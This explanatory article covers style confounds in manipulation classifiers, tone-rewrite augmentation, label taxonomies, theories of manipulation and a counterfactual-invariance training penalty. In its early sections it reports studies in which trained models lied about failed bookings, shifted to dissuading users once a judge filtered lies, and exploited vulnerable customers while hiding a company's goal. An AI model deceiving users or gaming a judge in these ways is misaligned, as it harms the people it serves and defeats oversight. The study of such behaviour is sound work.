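# Training manipulation classifiers to ignore tone, affect and certainty

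## Manipulation classifiers and why tone misleads them

A manipulation classifier is a model that judges or scores how manipulative a text is. The text may be a social media post, a conversation or a chatbot's reply. Some classifiers are language models further trained on labeled examples. Others are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) prompted to act as judges. What should count as manipulation is disputed, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a workable definition. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person to weigh them.

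The most obvious use of manipulation classifiers is moderation. Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi (2025), in *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*, describe a competition in which 22 teams built systems to find manipulation in posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels. A classifier could also warn the person being manipulated. Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* proposes this for private conversations, but notes that current models tend to mistake foul language for manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, suggest that a browser extension, a hosting platform or a consumer-protection body could screen the advice customers get from company chatbots.

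AI developers also use classifiers on their own models. Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM judge check replies from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, for eight manipulative cues. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal.

A classifier's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts toward whatever scored well, so a judge can subtract points for bad behavior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) applies such penalties to every output during training, though for undesirable behaviors in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues,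 2024) used LLM judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In one of its simulations, a booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. A model trained only on user approval learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. The experiment did not isolate tone, but a model could similarly avoid a penalty that falls mainly on heated wording by manipulating calmly.

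### Four messages and a thousand texts

Tone is how something is said. "GET YOUR CLAIM IN!!" and "Please submit your claim" make the same request in different tones. Tone includes affect and certainty. Affect is the emotion a text expresses or tries to arouse, as in "I'm terrified you'll lose this money." Certainty is how confidently a text states its claims, including its use of hedges and intensifiers. "The refund will definitely arrive on Monday" is more certain than "The refund may arrive on Monday," but the two sentences also promise slightly different things, so certainty can be hard to separate from content.

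Jiang and colleagues describe an airline customer who is very short of money and must choose between a 150-dollar voucher and a 420-dollar refund. Without instructions from the airline, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to choose the voucher. The four messages below are invented examples based on the same choice, and they assume that both offers are open until Friday. "Heated" means emotional and emphatic wording, and "calm" means wording without emotion or emphasis.

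| Type | Message | Training texts | Reversed test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated, manipulative | "Take the 150-dollar voucher NOW! It's all that's left, and after tonight there'll be NOTHING!" | 400 | 100 |
| Calm, manipulative | "The 150-dollar voucher is the only compensation left, and it expires tonight. I would suggest taking it." | 100 | 400 |
| Heated, honest | "STOP! Don't take that voucher! You can get 420 dollars BACK, but only until Friday!" | 100 | 400 |
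| Calm, honest | "You can claim a 420-dollar refund until Friday, which is worth more than the voucher." | 400 | 100 |

Both manipulative messages tell the same two falsehoods, and both honest ones give the same advice for the same reason. Calm manipulation also appears in tests of language models. Jiang and colleagues told assistants to hide the airline's or shop's goal and to write like a neutral adviser. Across nine open-source models, the hidden goal still made assistants more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.2 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for matched customers without that worry.

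The table describes an invented training set of 1,000 texts. A rule that ignores content and labels every heated text manipulative and every calm text honest gets 400 + 400 training texts right, or 80%. On the test set with the correlation reversed, it gets 100 + 100 right, or 20%, which is worse than chance. A correlation that lets a classifier score well by reading tone alone is a style confound.

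Why would a classifier settle for such a rule when the content is there to read? Mostly because content is harder. Suppose the model can also pick up a content cue that points to the right label for 75% of texts, whatever their tone. In the training set a heated text is four times as likely to be manipulative as honest. A content cue that points to "honest" cuts those odds by a factor of three, which leaves them at 4 to 3, and the best guess is still "manipulative." The same happens in reverse for calm texts. Tone wins every disagreement, so a learner that makes ideal use of both cues behaves exactly as if it had never seen the content. On the reversed set the neglected content cue would have scored 75%. (Real content cues are strong for some texts and weak for others, so they would presumably win some of the time.)

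### Where the correlation comes from

Tone can correlate with the label because of how researchers collected the texts, because of how annotators react to tone, or because tone is part of the manipulation itself.

Manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, so researchers have to search for it, and how they search affects which kinds they find. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip*, one of the first datasets of manipulative conversation, from film scripts. They kept dialogues that matched one of 175 key phrases, such as "nobody cares about me," or that were flagged by a smaller language model they had trained to detect likely manipulation. Manipulation that avoids those phrases and doesn't resemble the model's training examples will tend to be missing from the data. Film dialogue also has its own tone. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which uses reality shows instead, warns that films follow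 tropes, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) describes MentalManip's language as often "dramatized or stylized" compared with dialogue from web videos.

None of this creates a style confound by itself, because the non-manipulative dialogues in MentalManip came from the same films through the same search. Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the dialogues and found similar distributions in both classes, with joy and anger the most common. They had also softened much of the profanity before annotators saw it, which removed one easy cue. The emotion check was coarse, since it gave each dialogue a single dominant emotion and did not measure certainty, but it is a counterexample to the idea that manipulative examples are always more emotional than non-manipulative ones. The risk of a confound is probably greater when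 the two classes come from different sources, such as scam reports for one and help-desk replies for the other.

Tone can also mislead the people who label the data. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional wording to fallacious arguments while keeping the faulty reasoning, then asked people to spot the fallacies. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell by 5.5% in relative terms. On naming the type of fallacy, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell by 14.5%. Emotional wording made people miss bad arguments. If annotators of a manipulation dataset made the same mistake, they would label heated manipulation "honest," which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. Fallacies are not manipulation, though, and in a preliminary check the models had preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases,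 so some of the drop may come from altered arguments. Still, the study shows that tone can affect human judgments. It could easily affect judgments of manipulation, since annotators don't agree closely on them. Those who labeled MentalManip reached an agreement of 0.596 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some definitions of manipulation include tone. Kyslyi and colleagues define it as "rhetorical or stylistic techniques" that aim to influence an audience without clear factual support. Their most frequent technique is loaded language, with 4,932 occurrences against 6,496 manipulative posts, or about three for every four posts. Better sampling would not remove this correlation, because style is part of the definition. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes the runner-up in the technique track of their competition, whose final classifier used word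 count and the presence of punctuation among its features. That is reasonable if style is part of manipulation, but risky if only the claims matter. Akbulut and colleagues also include appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency among their eight cues.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, doubts that wording can identify manipulation. A passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident does nothing wrong, and "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. He concludes that emotional words are unlikely to be reliable indicators. Fear and guilt could still be more common in manipulative texts overall, but a classifier that relied on them could misjudge individual cases like the shouting passenger.

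The counts in a dataset do not show which source produced the link between tone and label. Suppose a dataset has 250 texts of each type, and annotators mislabel 150 of the heated honest texts as manipulative and 150 of the calm manipulative texts as honest. The labeled counts are then 400, 100, 100 and 400, as in the table, but 300 labels are wrong. A classifier that judged every text correctly would agree with these labels 70% of the time, while the tone-only rule would agree 80% of the time.

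So the right remedy depends on the source. If the source is how the texts were collected, the labels are sound, and the developer can add the missing kinds of text or give the rare ones more weight. If the source is the annotators, the labels need to be corrected, because rewriting a mislabeled text in a new tone only produces another mislabeled text. If tone is part of the manipulation, removing it discards evidence, so someone first has to decide which parts of tone should count.

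### Four remedies and three measures

Counterfactual data augmentation adds two kinds of edited copies to the training texts. A label-flipping edit changes only enough of a text to reverse its correct label, and keeps the tone. For example, the heated manipulative message might become "Take the 420-dollar refund NOW! It's the better offer, and after Friday there'll be NOTHING!" A tone rewrite changes the tone but keeps the content and label, such as by turning the original heated message into its calm counterpart.

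Adversarial removal trains the encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into a list of numbers (its representation), so that a second model cannot predict tone from those numbers. Concept erasure has the same goal, but edits the representation after the encoder has produced it.

Group-robust training divides examples into groups by label and tone, then targets the group on which the model does worst. In the example, it would put more weight on the 100 calm manipulative texts and the 100 heated honest ones. In content-focused labeling, annotators answer questions about claims, omissions and intent, and are instructed to disregard tone.

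Much of this work aims for counterfactual invariance, which means the classifier's output would stay the same if someone changed only the tone of the text. Researchers use several measures to check how close a classifier comes to this ideal.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on texts that come from a different source than the training texts or have different correlations. The reversed test set above is one such test. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. It is 0% for the tone-only rule, which misclassifies every calm manipulative text and every heated honest text. Averages can hide weak groups in practice too. With open-source assistants, Jiang and colleagues' detector missed 15.0% to 28.6% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8.1% to 15.8% for matched customers who had stated the opposite. They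 suspect that comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words.

The flip rate is the share of test texts whose predicted label changes when only the tone changes. It is 100% for the tone-only rule. The edits must leave the correct label unchanged. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar-looking test, replacing the customer's disclosure with its opposite while keeping the reply the same, but they scored the detector on the 4,226 replies whose correct label changed with the disclosure. The detector should change its prediction on those replies, so the result is not a flip rate.

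A classifier can pass any one of these tests and fail another. One that calls every text honest has a flip rate of zero and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The tone-only rule scores 80% out of distribution if the new texts come from another platform where heat and manipulation go together just as often. Good worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a low flip rate either. On a test set that contains every text in both tones, a classifier can be right on 80% of each group and still flip its verdict on 40% of the texts, because the 20% it gets wrong in heated form may be entirely different from the 20% it gets wrong in calm form.

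Even careful balancing of groups gives limited protection against unfamiliar material. Jiang and colleagues balanced their data so that neither the scenario nor the customer's message alone revealed the label. They then trained detectors on three kinds of customer vulnerability and tested them on a fourth. These detectors had an AUROC of 73.0, compared with 84.0 for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four kinds. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random exploitative reply above a random non-exploitative one, so guessing would score 50.

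## Whether tone, affect and certainty are part of what makes a message manipulative

Counterfactual invariance is a sensible goal only if changing a message's tone never changes whether it is manipulative. This seems true of many messages. If a customer believes the airline assistant's false claim that the 150-dollar voucher is the only compensation left, they give up a refund worth 270 dollars more, whether the assistant shouts the claim or mentions it in passing. Similarly, telling the customer that a refund exists is just as useful in capital letters. On this view, whether a message is manipulative depends on what it claims, implies and leaves out, not on its tone.

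Calm wording may even make a false claim more believable. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), which gives instructions to people who annotate news articles for the European Commission, notes that the usual structure of a news report obscures the ideological positions behind it. A classifier that treated neutral prose as a sign of honesty would be easy to fool with a message written like a news report.

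But some messages contain almost nothing except tone. Suppose the customer asks about the refund a second time and the assistant replies, "How DARE you ask me that again?!" The reply makes hardly any claims, and no false ones. If the customer gives up, the anger is the reason. A calm version, "Please don't ask me that again," would be poor service but would put little pressure on the customer. MentalManip calls this tactic "brandishing anger" and defines it as using anger to shock the victim into submission.

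Guilt trips and fear appeals are harder to categorize, because a text can arouse an emotion without expressing it. "I'll manage on my own, as I did last Christmas" is calm but can still make its reader feel awful. A doctor who writes "The scan shows a tumor" frightens the reader without expressing any fear. A tone rewrite reliably removes only the emotion in the wording, so varying exclamation marks and emotional adjectives is a poor test of how a classifier handles a calmly worded guilt trip.

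### What theories of manipulation imply about tone

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and tone plays quite different roles in their theories. One popular theory, among several that Klenk reviews, is that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation, as when someone uses guilt to get a donation for a charity. If an appeal to emotion were enough to bypass reason, emotional wording would itself be evidence of manipulation. Klenk argues that this theory is both too broad and too narrow. People accept much testimony without deliberating, and that doesn't make the testimony manipulative. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative, yet they don't obviously bypass reason. Heated wording can also prompt deliberation, as when a customer reads "STOP! Don't take that voucher!" and compares the two offers for the first time.

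Klenk credits the philosopher Robert Noggle with the theory that to manipulate someone is to try to trick them into violating some norm of belief, desire or emotion, for instance by believing something false or feeling an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. On this theory, the amount of emotion in a message doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. Alarm about a deadline is appropriate if the deadline is real, but a trick if the sender invented it. The theory should also cover misplaced calm, as when someone tricks a patient out of a justified worry by soothing them. Tone matters only in relation to the facts, so a classifier without access to the facts cannot tell whether the tone is appropriate.

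Other writers treat pressure as a mark of manipulation. A manipulator can make refusal unpleasant without hiding anything or saying anything false. The tone itself can be the pressure, as in the angry reply about the refund, although people also make threats quietly.

Kenton and colleagues, whose work on language agents Klenk discusses, combine all three ideas and count an influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks or pressures. They use a wide definition for safety, because it catches more cases. Klenk objects that a combined definition can inherit the false positives of each of its parts, and that it hides which kind of manipulation a designer needs to prevent. The objection seems especially strong for tone, because a single label would cover both messages that manipulate entirely through tone and messages whose tone plays no part in the manipulation. No single instruction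 about tone could suit both.

Klenk prefers a theory based on indifference. He proposes that an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the method in order to show the other person reasons. He gives the example of a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and responds, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Under the indifference theory, this message is manipulative if the assistant uses shame simply because it proved effective at changing what people order, even if the meal really was unhealthy.

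This theory also covers manipulation that nobody planned. Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which software shows users two designs and keeps whichever gets more sales or clicks. The person running the test may have no wish to trick anyone and still end up with a manipulative design. By the same reasoning, a message that wins such a test is manipulative because of how the software selected it, whether its tone is heated or calm. So on Klenk's theory, neither tone is a reliable sign of manipulation.

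### Sorting the labels that datasets use

Philosophers have not agreed on whether tone is part of manipulation, but dataset builders still have to choose labels, and their lists show where tone enters in practice. The 2025 Ukrainian competition on Telegram posts used ten techniques, which *Hidden Persuasion* reproduces with the organizers' definitions. Piskorski and colleagues define 23 techniques for news articles, and MentalManip has 11 for conversations.

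The table sorts these 44 labels by whether a text that deserves the label would still deserve it after a rewrite in a flat tone that keeps every claim. If the label should always disappear, it is a wording label. If it should always remain, it is a content label. If the answer depends on the text, it is mixed.

| Label set | Wording | Content | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Telegram posts (10) | **2:** loaded language, thought-terminating cliché | **4:** bandwagon, whataboutism, cherry picking, straw man | **4:** glittering generalities, euphoria, appeal to fear, FUD (fear, uncertainty, doubt) |
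| News articles (23) | **4:** loaded language, slogans, conversation killer, repetition | **13:** guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation, appeal to popularity, appeal to values, straw man, red herring, whataboutism, causal oversimplification, false dilemma, slippery slope, appeal to time | **6:** name calling, flag waving, appeal to authority, appeal to fear, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation |
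| MentalManip (11) | **1:** brandishing anger | **7:** denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalization, playing the victim, playing the servant, accusation | **3:** shaming or belittlement, intimidation, persuasion or seduction |
| All (44) | **7** | **24** | **13** |

Loaded language means emotionally charged words that a writer uses to influence the audience. Whataboutism means answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy. Changing the tone doesn't remove that accusation, so whataboutism is a label for content. Glittering generalities are words like "freedom" and "justice" that a writer uses to stir feeling instead of making an argument.

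Some of the placements are debatable. "Fascist" is both an insult and a claim about someone's politics, so name calling is mixed. Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators to distinguish appeal to authority from ordinary sourcing by whether the tone relies on the authority's weight, so that label may not be purely about content. In MentalManip's definition, intimidation works through veiled threats. "Watch your step," a phrase Wang and colleagues searched for, may be a threat or a warning about the stairs, and a flat rewrite could lose the difference. Even if every mixed label moved to the wording column, content labels would still be the majority, by 24 to 20.

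The majority disappears when one counts how often annotators use each label. *Hidden Persuasion* gives counts for the Ukrainian test set that add up to 7,543 uses. The two wording labels account for 3,654 of them, or 48%, while mixed labels make up 32% and content labels 19%. Loaded language is also the largest category in *A dataset for detecting emotional manipulation techniques in Lithuanian text* (Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues, 2026), for which annotators marked 14 techniques in 1,000 online comments. It accounts for 1,594 of the 5,300 marked passages and appears in 712 comments. Most of the comments came from a pool that the researchers had built by searching for likely targets of hate speech, which probably favored heated comments.

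A classifier that is fully invariant to tone cannot predict labels that depend on wording. Suppose a developer takes 100 posts correctly labeled as loaded language and writes a calm version of each, with the same claims and no loaded words. The label no longer applies to the calm versions. The classifier gives both versions of a post the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them and scores 100 out of 200, which is no better than chance, however much training data it had. The same problem arises earlier, during data augmentation, if the developer adds the calm versions to the training set and copies the original labels across, because all 100 copied labels are wrong.

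A calm rewrite affects the broader label "manipulative" less predictably. It may make a post harmless if loaded language was the only technique, but a post that also cherry-picks its facts stays misleading. So the developer needs to know why annotators called a text manipulative before deciding whether a rewrite can keep the label.

Annotators need similar care with mixed labels. Piskorski and colleagues warn them that words about fear or values do not by themselves justify a label such as appeal to fear. The text must also state or imply what the fear is meant to support. In their examples, annotators should mark an appeal to fear when Vladimir Putin argues that Russia must act because Ukrainian forces would otherwise invade. When a writer criticizes Putin for using fear to justify the war, they should mark an attack on his reputation, because the writer mentions fear but does not use it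 to win support.

It is also unclear whether these techniques amount to manipulation. Piskorski and colleagues give Martin Luther King's call to make the promises of democracy real as an example of appeal to time. They also use the label "appeal to authority" whether or not the authority is valid. This is consistent with their purpose, which is to find persuasion techniques. But a developer who renames the labels "manipulation" will train a classifier to flag honest messages as manipulative.

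It is easy to equate persuasive style with manipulation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that highlights sentences containing any of the 23 techniques. The tool is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. Milner and colleagues contrast an "objective tone" with "manipulative language" when they explain a separate feature that identifies an article's genre. This contrast overlooks calm manipulation and heated but honest warnings. The genre classifier itself has no category for manipulation, and sorts articles into reporting, opinion and satire.

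### What a calmer paraphrase keeps

A tone rewrite works only if the tone of a sentence can be removed without changing its claim. The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought this was often possible. He distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which is true or false, from the coloring its words add. "The dog howled all night" and "The cur howled all night" express the same thought, but "cur" adds contempt. A rewriter can swap such words and keep the label, unless the purpose of the message was to convey contempt.

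Christopher Potts, a linguist, studied words such as "damn," which he called expressives. "The damn form is due on Friday" is true if the form is due on Friday. Someone who answers "No, it isn't" disputes the date, not the speaker's irritation. So a rewriter can delete "damn" without changing the claim. Potts also observed that people struggle to paraphrase expressives in ordinary descriptive words. "I am irritated about the form" only describes the feeling that "damn" vents. A neutral paraphrase therefore loses something even when it keeps every claim. Usually the rewriter wants that loss, but if the speaker was swearing to frighten someone, the rewriter has removed the manipulation and kept only the claim about the due date.

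Loaded language is often harder to separate from a message's claims than "damn" is. Piskorski and colleagues use "invasion" as an example and consider "Russian invasion" more loaded still. But "invasion" also means that an army entered a country by force. Replacing it with "events" loses that claim, and "special military operation" adopts one side's vocabulary. Another of their examples accuses someone of feeding people "trash," which expresses disgust but also makes a claim about quality. So although loaded language is defined by its wording, many cases contain a claim that a calm rewrite would weaken or change. Some sentences may have no neutral version that all sides would accept as equivalent.

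### Certainty is mostly content

"This may cause harm" and "This will cause harm" are different claims. If a drug injures one patient in a hundred, a doctor who tells a patient "This may harm you" is right, but one who says "This will harm you" is almost certainly wrong. A rewriter who replaces "may" with "will" to change the tone turns an honest warning into one that is almost certainly false, and the original message's label may no longer apply.

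A rewriter can safely remove only some hedges, because others affect what the speaker commits to. In "The refund is about 420 dollars," the hedge changes the amount the speaker is claiming. In "I think the refund is 420 dollars," the amount is exact but the speaker vouches for it less firmly. In "I would suggest taking the voucher," the hedge is mostly politeness and can be removed fairly freely, since "Take the voucher" gives the same advice.

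Confidence can still be manipulative when it exceeds the evidence. None of the three label sets has a category for this, but several labels come close. Piskorski and colleagues list a Polish phrase meaning "it is an indisputable fact" under conversation killers, phrases that discourage further discussion. Their slippery slope label covers writers who assert, without proof, that one step leads to a chain of others. One example is the claim that legalizing cannabis "will lead to every drug in the world becoming legal." Changing "will" to "could" would make this a speculative worry, which is much easier to defend.

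Expressing too little confidence can also mislead. Suppose the airline pays 60% of refund claims in full and rejects the rest. A claim is then worth 252 dollars on average, which is more than the 150-dollar voucher. The assistant might write, "You could try for the refund, but there's really no guarantee you'd get anything." This is true and modest in tone, but it could still push a customer toward the worse choice because it leaves out the odds and makes a likely payment sound unlikely. A customer who can't risk getting nothing might reasonably take the voucher, but would still want to know the odds. The Ukrainian task has a label for sowing doubt, FUD, but its definition requires that the doubt cause fear.

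A climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist can both write "this is an established fact." A classifier that penalizes certainty would wrongly flag the scientist, but one that ignores it would miss that the conspiracy theorist's certainty is unfounded. Judging either claim requires knowing the evidence for it, which the sentence alone may not contain.

### Whether manipulation shows in the text

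Klenk turns this difficulty into a general argument against identifying manipulation from wording. He distrusts emotional words as a sign of manipulation because appealing to emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and he doubts that any other identifiable feature of a text has an inherent connection to it. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which a child may say to a brother who did promise to lend a bicycle, or someone else may say to guilt a person into giving them money. Klenk thinks one cannot reliably classify the sentence without considering the speaker's motives or how the influence came about.

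A classifier that judges single sentences can be only so accurate when the same sentence can be manipulative or harmless. Suppose a sentence occurs 100 times in a test set, 60 times in guilt trips and 40 times in harmless conversations. A deterministic classifier that receives only the sentence must give the same verdict every time, so it can be right at most 60 times. A larger model or better training would not raise this limit, because the input lacks the context needed to tell the two uses apart.

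A whole conversation contains more evidence than a single message. Earlier turns may show that nobody promised anything, or that the speaker brings up the promise whenever the other person refuses a request. MentalManip uses dialogues with an average of 6.5 turns for this reason. Its search phrases illustrate Klenk's point, since they include "I do not remember" and "it was not intentional," which most people say without any bad motive. The annotators evidently found the surrounding dialogue informative. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues and judged 899 of them not to be manipulative, although a search designed to find manipulation had selected every one. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because annotators can share a mistaken reaction to tone.

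Context only partly solves the problem. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as influence for the manipulator's benefit, but a conversation may never reveal who benefits, so their annotators had to infer it.

Klenk's argument is also a problem for classifiers that judge only content. "The 150-dollar voucher is the only compensation left" is a lie if the airline also offers refunds and a helpful fact if it doesn't, and a classifier can't tell which from the claim alone. So training a classifier to ignore tone and concentrate on claims solves only part of the problem. The classifier also needs the airline's actual offers or some other way to check the claim. A company auditing its own assistant can supply these, along with the instructions it gave the assistant, but a browser extension with access only to the chat usually can't.

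A classifier needs only a correlation, not an inherent connection, so Klenk's argument does not rule out a classifier with decent average accuracy, though such a classifier remains exposed to style confounds. For a classifier that sees only text, a narrower output is easier to defend. A reader can check "This message uses anger to discourage a question" against the words, but often can't do the same for "This sender is manipulating you".

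### When a classifier should ignore tone

Tone is irrelevant when removing it would leave both the influence and the label in place. The false claim about the voucher is the clearest case, and most examples of the 24 content labels should be similar. Counterfactual invariance is the right goal for these cases, because a classifier that changes its verdict when someone removes the capitals is wrong about one of the two versions.

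In other messages, tone matters only together with content. If there really is a gas leak, "GET OUT NOW! There's a gas leak on your floor!" is an honest warning, while "Oh, and there's a gas leak on your floor, by the way" could be a way to keep someone from leaving. If a toaster warranty really is about to expire, "Your toaster warranty ends this month! DON'T LOSE YOUR PROTECTION!" uses alarm to sell something trivial, while "Your toaster warranty ends this month" is a harmless reminder. If one accepts those four judgments, a rule based on tone alone gets two of them right. A classifier that ignores tone and relies on the topic also gets only two, because the correct label changes with the tone in both pairs. To get all four, a classifier has to check whether the alarm fits the danger. Similarly, it has to check whether a message's confidence fits the evidence.

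Finally, tone can itself be the manipulation. "How DARE you ask me that again?!" works through anger, and a calm version would not have the same effect. Belittling sarcasm often depends on tone too, as do some veiled threats. Training a classifier to ignore tone will make it worse at detecting these messages.

Identifying these differences requires reading the whole message, not just particular words or punctuation marks. Capital letters are irrelevant in the false voucher message, excessive in the toaster advertisement and part of the attack in "How DARE you." Removing them from all three would be harmless in the voucher message but would change how the other two affect the reader.

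## What the theory of invariance promises and what it costs

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual invariance mathematically and shows how to train for it without examples of the same text in two tones.

In their notation, X is a text, Z is the property that should not matter (here, tone) and f is the classifier. X(z) is the text as it would have been if its tone had been z and nothing else had changed. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to tone if

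f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all tones z and z′,

apart from cases that have probability zero. For the voucher message, X(heated) might be "Take the 150-dollar voucher NOW!" and X(calm) might be "I would suggest taking the 150-dollar voucher." The customer receives only one of them, so a dataset of real messages doesn't contain the pair.

Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts by cause and effect. Tone does not affect the first part, such as the claim that no other compensation is left. The second part, such as the capital letters in the same message, does not affect the label. The third part, such as the rebuke in "How DARE you ask me that again?!", depends on tone and also affects the label. They prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the first part. An invariant classifier therefore ignores the rebuke as well as the capital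 letters. The division is a device for proofs and does not include a procedure for sorting the words of a real message.

### Why the origin of the labels matters

Each message in ordinary data comes in only one tone, so the data cannot directly show whether a classifier is invariant to tone. Veitch and colleagues looked for a pattern that every invariant classifier must produce in ordinary data, and found that the pattern depends on how the labels came about.

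If annotators read a message and then judge it, the text causes the label. MentalManip was labeled this way, even though its annotators were trying to infer what the speaker wanted. The label causes the text if it records the author's intent. For example, if a researcher tells a chatbot to manipulate users in half of its conversations and labels each conversation by the instruction, the instruction shapes the wording. Eisenstein (2022) calls this distinction "vexed" in *Informativeness and Invariance*, and many tasks fit either description.

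Tone and label can also correlate when neither affects the other. They may share a cause (confounding), as when one platform has both angrier users and stricter annotators. Or the correlation may come from how texts enter the dataset (selection), as when people report heated scams more often than calm ones.

Veitch and colleagues prove three results about the predictions of any invariant classifier:

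- If the label causes the text, predictions are independent of tone within each label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where Y is the label.
- If the text causes the label and there is no selection, predictions are independent of tone outright, written f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the text causes the label and the correlation comes from selection alone, predictions are independent of tone within each label, provided the correlation is "purely spurious." This means that the tone, together with the part of the text that tone doesn't affect, already contains everything the text can reveal about the label.

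Outright independence means that heated and calm texts get the same distribution of scores. Independence within each label means that this holds separately among manipulative texts and among honest texts.

The invented training set of 1,000 texts shows why the difference matters. Of its 500 heated texts, 400 are labeled manipulative and 100 honest. Of its 500 calm texts, 100 are labeled manipulative and 400 honest. These counts could come from collecting unequal numbers of each kind of text and labeling them all correctly, or from collecting equal numbers and mislabeling 300. The table shows how often a classifier would flag texts if it judged every one correctly from content alone.

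| Texts | Flagged: uneven collection, correct labels | Flagged: even collection, 300 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All heated | 80% | 50% |
| All calm | 20% | 50% |
| Heated, labeled manipulative | 100% | 62.5% |
| Calm, labeled manipulative | 100% | 100% |
| Heated, labeled honest | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, labeled honest | 0% | 37.5% |

The independence condition to enforce depends on how the data were collected and labeled. If collection was uneven, the correct classifier's predictions are independent of tone only within each label. If tone misled the annotators, the predictions are independent of tone overall but not within each label.

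The wrong choice can cause many errors. If a developer enforced outright independence on the unevenly collected set, the classifier would have to flag equal numbers of heated and calm texts. But 400 heated texts and only 100 calm ones deserve a flag, so at least 300 verdicts would be wrong. The same limit applies to adversarial removal. If an encoder's output contained no information about tone, any classifier built on it would flag heated and calm texts at the same rate, so its accuracy on this set could be at most 70%.

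### A penalty for dependence on tone

Veitch and colleagues enforce the chosen condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. Each function in a family of smooth functions is applied to the classifier's outputs for two groups of texts and averaged within each group. The MMD is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in the family. With the family Veitch and colleagues used, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

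Let Z be 1 for heated texts and 0 for calm ones, and let Y be 1 for manipulative texts and 0 for honest ones. The marginal penalty, for outright independence, is

MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) ).

The conditional penalty, for independence within each label, is

MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1) ).

Training then minimizes the usual classification loss plus λ times the penalty. A larger λ puts more weight on independence. The method needs a tone label for every training text but no rewrites.

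Veitch and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In a synthetic test, the model predicted whether a review's star rating was high or low. For each review, they flipped a coin to choose one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy." They sampled the reviews so that the suffix was correlated with the rating. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes gave an exact counterfactual for every review. The swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and at best 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

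A meaningless suffix is much easier to separate from content than tone is. In a more realistic test, Veitch and colleagues used sentiment in place of tone and measured it by star ratings. One task was to predict whether readers had voted a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the product shapes the text. They made sentiment correlate with both labels, then tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing task, the mismatched marginal penalty made them more sensitive, so a developer who guesses the causal direction wrongly may make the problem worse.

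They also changed the correlation between sentiment and label in the test data. Models without a penalty became much less accurate, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than chance when the correlation was strongly reversed. The matching penalty improved accuracy under such changes but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set. The adjective swap is a crude edit, because replacing "great" with "terrible" changes what the review claims and might well change how helpful it is.

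The conditional penalty also improved worst-group accuracy on a sentence-pair dataset used to test group-robust training. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, so its predictions were perfectly invariant but useless.

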